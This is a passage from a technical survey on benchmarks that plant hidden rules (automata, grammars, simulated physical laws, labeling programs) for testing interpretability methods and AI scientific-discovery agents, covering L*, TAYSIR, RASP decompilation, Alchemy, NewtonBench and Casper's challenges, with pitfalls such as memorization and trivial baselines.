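Analysts with black-box access to a network can choose which strings to have labeled, unlike entrants in Abbadingo, and this makes automata much easier to recover. The standard method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It queries a "teacher" about whether particular strings belong to the language, builds an automaton from the answers, and checks with the teacher whether the automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a string that the automaton misclassifies, and L* uses that string to revise the automaton.

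In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, much as an automaton changes state. It is easy to run the network on a string and see whether it accepts, but nobody can check an automaton against the network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped the network's hidden states into a rough automaton and compared it with the one from L*. When the two disagreed on a string, either the L* automaton was wrong or the grouping was too coarse, and they corrected whichever it was.

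Older methods relied on the hidden states alone. In the simplest version, which *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses on a parity task, each distinct hidden state becomes a state of the automaton, and the researcher feeds in every symbol to see which state follows. Hidden states are rarely exactly equal, so researchers usually cluster similar ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) studied how consistent the results are, after an earlier objection that they depend on the hidden state's initial values.

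Most of this work tests methods on languages that somebody picked by hand, especially the seven Tomita languages, which include strings made only of 1s, repetitions of 10, and strings without 000. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still used them to compare its method with the best earlier one, although it also proposed a new benchmark with infinite alphabets. An analyst who knows the list can identify the language by checking whether the network accepts 1, 10 and 000, because each of the seven gives a different combination of answers. A test on these languages can show that an extraction method works, but not that it found a rule nobody expected.

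Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process a whole string at once and have no hidden state that changes with each symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. The transformer learned 11 of 16 hand-picked languages, and the extracted automaton agreed with it on every test string for 8 of those 11.

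On the rule about divisibility by three, the transformer did no better than chance (48 percent). The extracted automaton had around 30 states instead of three, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the transformer had memorized long patterns. This is weak evidence, because the automaton matched the transformer on only 69 percent of strings. On parity, the transformer was again at chance, but strangely, the automaton matched it on 99.6 percent of strings, while the recurrent network from which the automaton was extracted matched the transformer on only 49.9 percent.

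### TAYSIR: simplifying trained networks

The 2023 TAYSIR competition gave entrants trained networks and asked for simpler models that behaved the same way. One track had 11 networks that accepted or rejected strings, and the other had 10 that predicted the next symbol. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *TAYSIR Competition* that more than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models.

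For the first track, the organizers picked six languages from MLRegTest, a collection of 1,800 generated datasets, and added protein data and a language from an artificial grammar. In the second track, four networks had learned from strings produced by randomly generated probabilistic automata, and most of the others had learned from real text, biological sequences or software data. The organizers trained over 10,000 networks, then dropped datasets that no network learned well enough and networks that their own simple method could reproduce. The chosen networks were therefore not a representative sample of the random draws.

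Half of the score measured how closely a model matched the network, and the other half measured its memory use and running time. Entrants got no credit for finding the original rule. Entrants reproduced the networks for six of the MLRegTest tasks with almost no errors. The organizers' baseline, which clustered hidden states, performed at chance on most of these tasks. The winning team treated each network as a black box and used an algorithm related to L*, so the contest gives no evidence that examining the networks' internals was necessary.

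The same team came first on all four networks trained on random machines. Its error was less than 1 percent of the baseline's on two of them, and between a quarter and a third of the baseline's on the other two, which were both trained on the same machine.

A low error does not show that a model has found the hidden rule. One network trained on the artificial grammar classified only 64 percent of strings correctly, so it had not learned the rule, yet the winning model matched its answers on 99.3 percent. On this task the second-placed model had an error of 7.2584 percent and the baseline 92.7416 percent. These add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always "no", so the second-placed model may have learned only which answer the network gave more often. On one of the protein networks, three entries, including the winner, had errors identical to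 seven decimal places, probably for the same reason. Designers can detect this by reporting the error of a constant answer. Other researchers can run such checks themselves, because the networks and data can be downloaded from the contest's website, *Transformers+RNN*.

### Turning transformers into programs

L* describes a network's behavior but not how it computes its answers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried to recover the computation in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). RASP is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which earlier positions to read, another averages the values at those positions, and a third transforms the result at each position.

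Huang and colleagues first rewrite the transformer's weights as an equivalent RASP program, which requires replacing layer normalization with a simpler operation. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines. They then delete every line whose removal barely changes the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations where possible. Both this program and the 56-line program from a one-layer network shrank to the same three lines. The short program averages the characters seen so far, which gives each character's share of the string, and outputs the one with the largest share. Another network had learned to track brackets nested up to four deep, and the program recovered from it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets.

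They counted a program as a success if it matched the network's answers at every position on at least 90 percent of inputs. They trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, because theory suggests that a transformer can handle longer strings when a short RASP program exists for the task. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, some networks handled longer strings, and the method recovered programs from them. For 14 of 17 formal languages, the networks handled longer strings, and the method worked on nine of those 14. It failed on the three languages whose networks did not handle longer strings.

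All of these tasks were hand-picked, and the languages again included Tomita's seven. One of the nine successes was the language of strings made only of 1s. Its program contains no computation, because at every position the string can only end or continue with another 1. For each task, Huang and colleagues also trained many networks and kept the one that performed best on long strings. When they trained networks with ten different seeds on a counting task, only one handled long strings well, and the method succeeded only on that one.

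Random automata would test whether the method's success rate of nine in 14 holds for rules that researchers did not choose. The large Abbadingo automata are unsuitable because their creators wanted rules without a short description, and the method looks for short programs. Automata with three to five states would be a better match, but the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty for a transformer. An automaton needs only two states to check whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. A network learned this rule perfectly, but the method could not recover a program, and according to theory a closely related version of RASP cannot express the rule. Parity also needs only two states, but the network trained on it got 94 percent right on short strings and 63 percent on the longest ones. Designers who discard networks that fail to learn would therefore remove rules like parity from the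 test.

### Random grammars

Automata have a fixed number of states, so they cannot check that brackets match when there is no limit on nesting depth. Context-free grammars can describe strings with this kind of nesting. A grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols, starting from S, until only letters remain. With the rules S → ab and S → aSb, for example, S can become ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on.

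*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses randomly generated grammars to test whether language models can apply a grammar given in the prompt. Its generator could also supply hidden rules. It draws some rules that turn a symbol into a letter and others that turn a symbol into two symbols, then removes rules that can never lead to a finished string. Petty and colleagues measure each grammar's size after this trimming, because trimming can make it much smaller.

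A small example shows how a random draw can go wrong. Suppose a grammar has the start symbol S, two other symbols A and B, and the letters a and b. Its rules are two of the four possible letter rules and three of the twelve possible pair rules (S, A or B on the left, and AA, AB, BA or BB on the right), all drawn at random. In 56 of the 220 possible draws of pair rules, about a quarter, no rule starts from S, so the grammar produces nothing. Designers can avoid this by always drawing at least one rule for S. Now suppose the draw is A → a, B → b, S → AB, A → AA and B → AB. All five rules are useful, so trimming removes none, but the grammar has three common defects.

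The symbol A can become any number of a's, and B can become any number of a's followed by one b, so the grammar only produces strings of one or more a's followed by a single b. An automaton with four states can recognize this trivial language, which uses none of the nesting that grammars allow.

The grammar is also ambiguous, meaning it can produce the same string in several ways. The string aab has two derivations, because the second a can come from either A or B. With ten a's instead of two, the string has 16,796 derivations. An analyst can therefore recover only the language from the network's behavior, not the grammar, so a shorter grammar for the same language should get full credit. No algorithm can decide for every pair of grammars whether they produce the same language, so designers have to compare answers on strings. Such an algorithm does exist for automata, and it also finds the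 shortest string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

Finally, the grammar accepts only one string of each length, so a network that always outputs "reject" is right on 2,047 of the 2,048 strings with eleven letters. Petty and colleagues track a related problem with a measure they call coverage. They aim for ten valid and ten invalid strings at each length from 1 to 50, and coverage is the share of those 1,000 strings that the generator can supply. Most of their grammars scored above 90 percent. The small grammar would reach about 53 percent despite supplying only 49 of the 500 valid strings, so designers should report coverage for valid strings separately.

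Valid strings are usually made by applying a grammar's rules at random, which can produce very uneven lengths. For example, if A is equally likely to become a or AA, half of the strings generated from A are a single letter, but a few are so long that the average length is infinite. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), which uses hand-picked grammars, avoids this by first choosing a length and then sampling from the strings of that length.

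Invalid strings need more care, because random letters are usually so unlike a valid string that a network can reject them without learning the grammar. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* therefore creates some invalid strings by making a few random changes to valid ones. Petty and colleagues used random letters in their main test but included a similar option in their code. Huang and colleagues found that networks could still use shortcuts on nested brackets even when the invalid strings were altered valid ones. They switched to training on valid strings only, with the network listing every symbol that could come next at each position.

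A designer can check a small grammar before training by running a parser on all 8,190 strings of one to twelve letters and computing the share of valid strings at each length. The designer can then find the smallest automaton that classifies every string correctly up to length 6, and repeat this for lengths 8, 10 and 12. If the automaton stops growing, as it does here at four states, the language probably has no unlimited nesting.

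Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, recovered grammars from the successive automata that L* builds from a network. When the language is nested, each automaton handles deeper nesting than the last. They look for the piece added each time and turn the repetition into a grammar rule. Later work, such as *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), has the same goal but uses automata that read trees instead of strings.

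Yellin and Weiss tested their method on languages built from the kind of repeating patterns that the method assumes. The recovered grammar covers nesting of any depth, whereas recurrent networks become less accurate as nesting gets deeper. The grammar can therefore be closer to the hidden rule than the network is, and comparing it only with the rule would credit the method with finding something the network has not learned. Testing the method on randomly drawn languages, including some without nesting, would show how often it reports nesting that is not there.

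## Drawing environment rules and physical laws

Automata and grammars classify strings they are given. An environment is a program that simulates a small world. Its rule determines what happens after an agent acts, and the agent sees only as much of the rule as its actions reveal. An environment generator must therefore draw a rule and ensure that an agent can discover it.

### What a generator can draw

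The simplest rule for a world is a transition table, which lists the situation that follows each action in each situation. For example, a world might have four rooms with two buttons in each, and each button moves the agent to one of the four rooms. The table then has eight entries, so there are 65,536 possible tables. The agent starts in one room and has to reach another, the goal.

If the generator draws tables uniformly, the agent cannot reach the goal in 26 percent of them. In another 44 percent, a single press from the starting room is enough, so an agent that presses buttons at random will soon succeed. The remaining 30 percent are solvable but need at least two presses. In 52 percent of all tables, at least one room is unreachable, so no experiment can reveal what the buttons there do. A short search of each table finds these problems before training. Designers can then redraw the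 bad tables, or score analysts only on the entries that an agent could observe.

A second kind of rule determines what happens when objects meet. XLand-MiniGrid, which Alexander Nikulin and colleagues released in 2023, is a grid world where, for example, a pyramid next to a square might turn into a circle. The agent sees the objects but not the rules. To make each task solvable, the generator works backward from the goal. It chooses the objects required for the goal, draws a rule that produces them, draws rules that produce the ingredients of that rule, and places the basic ingredients on the grid. It can also add distractor rules that use up an ingredient without producing anything useful, so an agent that combines objects at random may get stuck.

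A reward rule decides which actions earn points. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) introduced a puzzle with such a rule. Nine pieces of various shapes and colors sit on a six-by-six board, and the player has to move them all into four buckets at the corners. After each move, the player learns only whether the game accepted it. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) explains that researchers build each rule from "atoms", which specify the buckets that accept pieces of a given shape, color and position. The active set of atoms can change during play, for example to make the player use the buckets in a fixed order.

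Researchers write these rules by hand, and the game randomizes only the pieces, but a generator could fill in the atoms. Assigning one of the four buckets to each of four shapes would give 256 possible rules, and a random move would succeed a quarter of the time under any of them. Four of these rules send every shape to the same bucket, so a player could clear the board under them without looking at the shapes.

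### Alchemy

Alchemy is a video game that redraws most of its rules for every episode but keeps a few principles fixed. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built it at DeepMind to test whether agents can learn how to learn. The agent has a table with three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone in a potion can change its size, color or shape, and with it the stone's value, which ranges from −3 to +15 points. A "chemistry" specifies which stones can occur, what they are worth and what each potion does. Each episode consists of ten one-minute trials with the same chemistry, and the game draws a new one for the next episode from 167,424 possibilities.

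In every chemistry, the six potion colors form three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise. An agent that knows the pairs can predict what green does after seeing what red does. Because of the pairing, there are only 48 ways to assign the colors to the three dimensions along which stones change.

Because the designers know the whole generator, they could write an "ideal observer", which keeps track of every chemistry that fits the evidence so far and chooses its actions accordingly. They compared it with two trained agents, IMPALA and VMPO, and with two simple programs.

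| Agent | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140 |
| Random potions until a stone reaches its top value | 146 |
| VMPO | 156 |
| Ideal observer | 284 |
| Program that knows the chemistry in advance | 289 |

VMPO closed only about 8 percent of the gap between the random program and the ideal observer. Its score was the same when a list of features replaced the images, so the low score did not come from trouble processing images or manipulating objects. The ideal observer is given only the generator at the start of each episode, yet it nearly matches the program that is given the chemistry, because a single trial usually rules out most of the possibilities.

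The random program earns half the maximum score without learning any chemistry, because a marker on each stone shows its current value. A decent score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has worked out the rule. Wang, King and colleagues also measured directly how much an agent could have learned from its experiments, by calculating how uncertain an ideal observer would still be after seeing the results of the agent's actions.

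### Rules in the weights and rules worked out while acting

When an agent trains on thousands of chemistries, its weights can come to hold a procedure for working out each new one, such as trying an unfamiliar potion and remembering the result. Memorizing one chemistry would not help, because the next episode will use another. According to Wang, King and colleagues, the agent slowly learns what the chemistries have in common over the whole of training, and quickly works out the current one within an episode. If there is only one chemistry, training adjusts the agent's weights until it picks the right potion at the first attempt, so the weights hold the rule itself.

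A test of knowledge extraction needs an agent trained on a single draw of the rules. An agent trained on many chemistries has no particular one in its weights before an episode starts. Analysts who correctly report the current chemistry must have found it in the agent's activations, which reflect what the agent has seen in that episode, and anyone with a log of the episode could have worked it out without the network. Designers who want results over many draws therefore have to train a separate agent on each, as Zhong and colleagues did with their decision trees.

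If the agent trained on many draws has learned the generator's principles, such as that red and green potions have opposite effects, then its weights contain some fixed knowledge. Analysts could try to extract it, but the designers chose this principle once, by hand, and anyone who thinks of red and green as opposite colors would guess it. Designers could instead pick one of the 15 ways to pair six colors at random, train an agent on many chemistries that follow that pairing, and ask analysts to identify the pairs.

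The same distinction applies to language models that explore a world during a test. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) had language models play a text version of Alchemy. Most of its experiments cleared each model's context after every episode, which removed everything the model had learned about the chemistry. The models never trained on the rule, and what they inferred was in the text of the conversation.

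An agent's first move often shows whether it has the rule in its weights or has to infer it. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent with a shape rule in its weights places the first piece correctly, while an agent that has to infer the rule succeeds about one time in four. Later moves are weaker evidence, because the agent may be copying a move that just worked. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agents received the current board, the last six boards on which a move had succeeded, and those moves. Some agents trained on one rule and others on combinations or sequences of rules.

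An agent needs this history if the rule depends on the order of the buckets, because it has to know where it is in the sequence. An agent with a plain shape rule in its weights should not need it. But *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same group rewrote the environment to show agents only the current board, early experiments did not reproduce the learning. The rewrite may have introduced other differences, so it is unclear how far the original agents relied on recent moves.

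### Altering a known law

For a world with physics, the hidden rule can be a formula, such as the force between two objects at a given distance. Drawing formulas entirely at random would give many that make no physical sense, so designers often start from a real law. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started from 12, including gravitation, Hooke's law of springs and Snell's law of refraction. They wrote each formula as a tree of operations and changed it in stages:

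1. One or two changes to an operation or a number in the original law give an easy version.
2. One or two further changes give a medium version.
3. One or two more give a hard version.

They did this three times for each law, which produced 108 altered laws. In one series, gravity changes from Gm₁m₂/r² to G′m₁m₂/r^1.5, then to G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5, and finally to G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. Each altered law appears alone and within two larger systems, for a total of 324 tasks. In a sound experiment, for example, the agent sets the gas and the distance to a wall and receives only the time an echo takes to return. It has the formula for that time, twice the distance divided by the speed of sound, so it can calculate the speed and study the hidden law that determines it.

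Changing an exponent in a law changes the units its constant needs. The ordinary gravitational constant has units of N·m²/kg², so the formula gives a force. If r² becomes r^1.5, the constant needs units of N·m^1.5/kg² instead. Zheng and colleagues made this adjustment for every law, which is why each law has to contain a constant. Designers who do the same should not tell the agent the new units, because the 1.5 in them reveals the exponent.

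Choosing units for a constant cannot make every formula dimensionally consistent. The sine of a squared length and the logarithm of a mass times a temperature are invalid whatever units the constant has. An earlier version of NewtonBench contained laws of both kinds, such as a spring force of 2(k′ + sin(x²)), and the later version replaced them.

### Checking that an agent could find the law

An altered law must also give different results from the familiar one in experiments that the agent can run. For example, one altered decay law raises the decay constant to the power 1.5. The agent can detect this change only if it can vary the constant, because with a single radioactive sample, the familiar law with a different constant would produce exactly the same curve.

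Noise and limited ranges can also hide the difference between an altered law and the familiar one. Doubling the distance divides the force by 4 under ordinary gravity and by about 2.8 under the r^1.5 version, a difference that is easy to detect. If the agent could change the distance by only 1 percent, the force would fall by about 2 percent or 1.5 percent, and a measurement error of 1 percent would obscure the difference. Designers can check for this by fitting the familiar law, with its constants free, to simulated experiments on the altered one. If the fit is as good as the noise allows, they should widen the range or draw a new law.

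Zheng and colleagues give a proof that every task is solvable without noise. The agent queries a suitable set of inputs, tries to fit each candidate formula to the answers, and finds that only one fits. But they assume that the possible formulas form a finite list and that some set of inputs tells them apart. Designers of a new generator would have to check this by running such a solver on each draw.

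They should also check for laws that break down. Some altered heat laws divide by the temperature difference, so the heat becomes infinite as the difference shrinks to zero. Zheng and colleagues sorted their 108 laws by plausibility and classified 24 as having new infinities or giving impossible values. They classified 14 others as well behaved but breaking a principle such as action and reaction, as when a gravitational force depends on only one of the two masses.

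Three of the researchers, who had backgrounds in the Physics Olympiad, chose the alterations by hand. They used the exponent 1.5 in altered versions of six of the 12 laws, so an analyst who had seen a few of these would try it early. Under their guidelines, each change should make a law more complex, but the altered gravity law with only one mass is simpler than the original. A generator that drew changes at random and automatically checked them against the guidelines would avoid both problems, and the designers could calculate the chance of a correct guess.

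Even so, altering a law protects against memorization far better than rearranging it. An older benchmark, LSR-Transform, rewrites known formulas to solve for a different variable. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got 35 percent of those right without any data, because a model that remembers the original formula can do the algebra. Every model they tested on NewtonBench without data scored zero.

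A model can still fall back on the familiar law when the evidence is hard to analyze. GPT-4.1 had plenty of measurements of the r^1.5 force but could not find the exponent without running code, so it submitted the inverse-square law. When it could run code, it tried 71 exponents and found the right one. GPT-5 recovered 90.3 percent of the easy laws that stood alone and 40.3 percent of the hard ones in complex systems. A formula counted as correct even if the values of its constants were wrong. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) ran all 324 NewtonBench tasks on models released this year.

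### Variants of published laws

Textbook laws are few and famous. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws instead on current research in six disciplines. For each of the 118 problems in its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, several language-model agents proposed variants of a published formula. The researchers screened the variants for fit to real data and scientific validity, and a final judge picked one for its simplicity and plausibility. The researchers then fitted the chosen formula's constants to the real data and built a simulator with realistic noise, which the tested models could query.

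This keeps the hidden law close to real science, but the process favors laws that an expert would find natural. One example takes a formula for earthquake shaking and adds a term for the gradual loss of energy with distance. Seismologists commonly include such a term, so a model that knows the field might propose it without running an experiment.

Models can also score points from memory. A complete recovery scores 1 point, and the published formula alone scores half a point. Huang, Liu and colleagues measured how often models could write down the best published formula from the names of the variables. All 14 models did so on 11 problems, none did on 46, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 44.1 percent of problems. If the hidden variants build on the same formulas, Opus could score about 22 points out of 100 from memory alone. It scored 58.7, and GPT-6 led with 72.5. Testing the models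 on the simulated laws without experiments would show how much of those scores came from experiments.

### Strange worlds made by hand

NewtonBench's guidelines forbid new variables, so the agent knows which quantities matter. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object in *DiscoverPhysics* that this removes much of the conceptual work of science. They also write that NewtonBench keeps the functional family of each law. This is only partly fair, since replacing m₁m₂ with m₁ + m₂ changes the form.

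Their own benchmark has 22 hand-designed simulated worlds. Some have invisible particles, forces that reverse over time or extra dimensions. In each round, the agent places test particles, chooses their speeds and charges, and receives noisy measurements of their paths. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes only if its predictions are accurate and its explanation scores at least 90 percent on a rubric written by experts.

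The strongest of 11 models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not write the best explanations, so scoring only predictions would have overstated the understanding it showed. However, the explanation score depends on another language model's judgment.

Hand-made worlds can include things that a generator that only changes exponents would never produce, such as an invisible particle. But nobody can calculate the chance of guessing a hand-made world's rules correctly. Physicists already discuss dark matter, extra dimensions and forces that fade quickly with distance, and a model asked for unusual physics would probably list them. With only 22 worlds, a few lucky guesses would noticeably change the result. Wiemann and colleagues publish 11 worlds and keep the others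 private, which protects against memorized answers but not against guesses.

Designers could combine the two approaches by drawing from a list of strange features. Suppose the generator picks one of five exponents and then tosses a coin for each of four features: an invisible particle, a force that varies over time, a force that fades quickly, and a force that one object exerts on another without a force in return. This gives 80 worlds, so a blind guess at the full structure has a 1 in 80 chance of being right. Every draw would still need the check for observable differences, because an invisible particle could be too far away to affect anything.

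### When nobody mentions a hidden law

Agents in NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics know that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did not tell the agent this. Their framework, LongChang, puts a language model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and lets it explore for up to 100 turns. The model can push and throw objects and build tools such as a pendulum. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law (for example, two balls rise when they are close together), and a fifteenth has ordinary physics.

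A discovery counts only if the report states the law correctly and its experiments support every claim. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7 percent of runs, and the other 11 models made none. The published rates match three runs per scene, so this is seven successes out of 42. The result depends heavily on the evidence requirement. Seven of the 12 models stated at least one law correctly, including Claude Opus 5, which also did so in 16.7 percent of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports had good evidence, but most described the law incompletely, for example by saying that two balls attract each other without finding how the force depends on distance.

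When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its success rate rose to 28.6 percent (12 of 42 runs). Without the ability to build tools, it succeeded in two runs. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the difficulty remains after a model knows what kind of thing to look for. The scene with ordinary physics serves the same purpose as a control task for probes. In that scene, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports for inventing an altered law or making unsupported claims.

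### Exploring a world is not reading a network

NewtonBench, SciLaws-Bench, DiscoverPhysics and LongChang test agents that explore a simulated world governed by a hidden law. The law is in the simulator's code, no network has learned it, and the agent sees only what the simulator returns. The scores therefore measure how well a model experiments, not whether interpretability methods work.

Designers can still use these worlds to test interpretability methods. They would draw one law at random, simulate many experiments, train a network to predict the results, and give analysts the network instead of the simulator. In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues did something similar with real data. They trained a network on thirty years of motion of the Sun, planets and major moons, then fitted a formula to what it had learned and recovered Newton's law of gravitation, which was already well known. With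 a randomly drawn law in place of Newton's, the same procedure would show whether the method recovers what the network learned or tends toward familiar formulas.

The analysts would also need a network that had learned to use the law in its computation throughout the range where the law holds. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora ask whether a network that accurately predicts a physical system does this. They point out that existing methods do not test where the part of the network that seems to compute the law stops doing so.

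The scores of exploring agents would then serve as a black-box baseline, since querying a network that has learned the law perfectly is much like querying the simulator. GPT-5 already found about 90 percent of NewtonBench's easy laws when they were tested in isolation, which leaves a white-box method little room to show an advantage. Designers would do better to choose laws that agents rarely recover from experiments, or to limit the number of queries.

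## Confirming that the network learned the rule

Designers use the hidden rule to label the training examples, and training only adjusts the network's weights to fit those labels. The network may fail to fit them, or it may learn one of the many other functions that agree with the rule on the training examples but differ from it elsewhere. In either case, analysts cannot find the hidden rule in the network, however good their tools are.

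### Memorizing the training examples

Networks can fit labels that follow no rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An image network, Inception, still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images. On new images it was right 9.78 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it got about 86 percent of new images right. Designers therefore cannot tell from perfect training accuracy alone whether a network has learned their rule or stored the examples.

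A network trained on a full random lookup table is meant to memorize it, but problems start when the training data leaves out some rows. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same randomly labeled images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each became more confident. So if designers train a network on 900 rows of a 1,024-row table, its answers on the other 124 depend on its starting weights, and questions about those rows test analysts on behavior that the training data did not determine.

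Designers can quickly check whether a network has learned a structured rule by training two networks on the same rule from different starting weights and comparing their answers on unseen inputs. Frequent disagreement means at least one network has not learned the rule. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both networks may have learned the same wrong rule.

### Parity and the limits of gradient descent

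Some rules are hard for a network to learn even with plentiful data. The standard example is parity, the odd-or-even rule. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error a little. This works well when a partly correct network makes fewer mistakes than a wrong one. With parity, a network that has found only some of the relevant fields does no better than one that has found none, so small changes to the weights barely reduce the error early in training.

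*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that networks learn parity over k of n fields abruptly, after a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Before then, training slowly strengthens the right solution while the error hardly changes, so designers who watch only the error may stop too early. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) states that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of parity functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

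In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a small transformer on parity over 9 of 18 fields, varying the amounts of data and training.

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

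With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorized them and learned almost nothing about other inputs. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it could not fit the training set. Training for ten times as many steps solved the problem completely. The 75.7 percent figure is an average over at least five runs, so it may combine runs in which the network learned the rule with runs in which it did not.

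A network that is accurate on the training examples but at chance on new ones needs more examples, and one at chance on both needs more training. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90 percent of the steps and then on all of it also helped. None of the settings Paren reports was enough for parity over 11 of 22 fields, where the best average accuracy on new examples was 70.2 percent. Small tests should not have this problem, because the same transformer reliably learned parity over 8 of 16 fields from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs.

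### Settling for a simpler rule

A network may also learn a simpler rule that resembles the hidden one, a tendency called simplicity bias. For yes-or-no rules, one measure of simplicity is sensitivity, the average number of fields that would each change the answer if flipped alone. A rule that copies one field has a sensitivity of 1, and parity over three fields has a sensitivity of 3. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random functions of a few fields after flipping some of the input bits at random. The transformers typically failed to learn these functions, yet their accuracy on validation data with the same noise was close to the best possible.

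A network can be as accurate as noisy data allows without learning the rule. Suppose the rule answers "yes" only when three particular fields are all "yes", and noise then flips each field a quarter of the time. When the network sees "yes" in all three fields, the chance that all three were originally "yes" is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, so its best answer is still "no". A network that always answers "no" is right 87.5 percent of the time, and no network can do better on this data. Designers who test only on inputs with the same noise won't notice that the network hasn't learned the rule. This kind of noise could enter a hidden-rule test if, for example, a language model writes the training sentences and gets some of the facts wrong.

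Easy clues can have a similar effect when the data is clean. Paren gave networks five easily learned clues that each matched the label only 60 percent of the time, and one clue, a longer parity, that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but had trouble using the reliable clue once it covered ten or more bits.

Random rules often contain easy clues to the answer. Suppose a rule over ten yes-or-no fields copies field A, except that it reverses the answer when fields B to F are all "yes". The exception covers one input in 32, so a network that has learned only to copy field A agrees with the rule on 96.9 percent of inputs and appears to have learned the whole rule, with a little noise.

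### Casper's challenges

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, ran into this problem with two public challenges in 2023. For each, Casper wrote a labeling program, trained a small network on its labels and asked people to recover the program from the network. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the purpose was to test interpretability on problems the solvers had not picked.

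In the second challenge, a one-layer transformer read two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. The planted program keeps a score that starts at zero:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take its remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if the score is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133.

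The answer is 1 if the final score is zero or more. Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network labeled 97.27 percent of the other half correctly.

In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out most of what the network does. The network has learned two numbers for each value of x and two for each value of y. It adds the first numbers together, adds the second numbers together, and answers 1 if both sums pass a threshold. This description reproduces about 91.5 percent of the network's answers and contains no square roots or remainders. To test it, they scrambled every part of the network's internal state that the description treats as irrelevant. The network still labeled 94.1 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6 percent without scrambling. They concluded that the network had memorized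 the training labels in compressed form and filled in the gaps from neighboring pairs, so nobody could read the original program from its weights.

Casper found that the network's mistakes all lay near the curved boundaries between regions, and that the network reproduced the bars created by the remainder in step 3 very well. Neither Casper nor the solvers explained the difference. One possible reason is that the remainder depends only on x. The training half contained about 56 pairs for each value of x, enough for the network to learn a separate number for each value without learning the formula. The curved boundaries depend on x and y together and run between the training points.

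Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because the solvers had explained the network well but had not recovered the program, which the original terms required.

The first challenge went better. The network classified images of handwritten digits, and the planted program gave one label to images at a medium distance from a reference image and the other label to images very close to it or very far away. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found detectors for the reference image and its opposite inside the network, and recovered the program. This network matched the planted labels on about 96 percent of test images, slightly less than the transformer did, so a higher score did not mean a more faithful copy of the rule. The challenge was also easier than Casper intended, because Casper had published the reference image as a hint and one person used it to find the program just by trying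 inputs.

### Checks before the test begins

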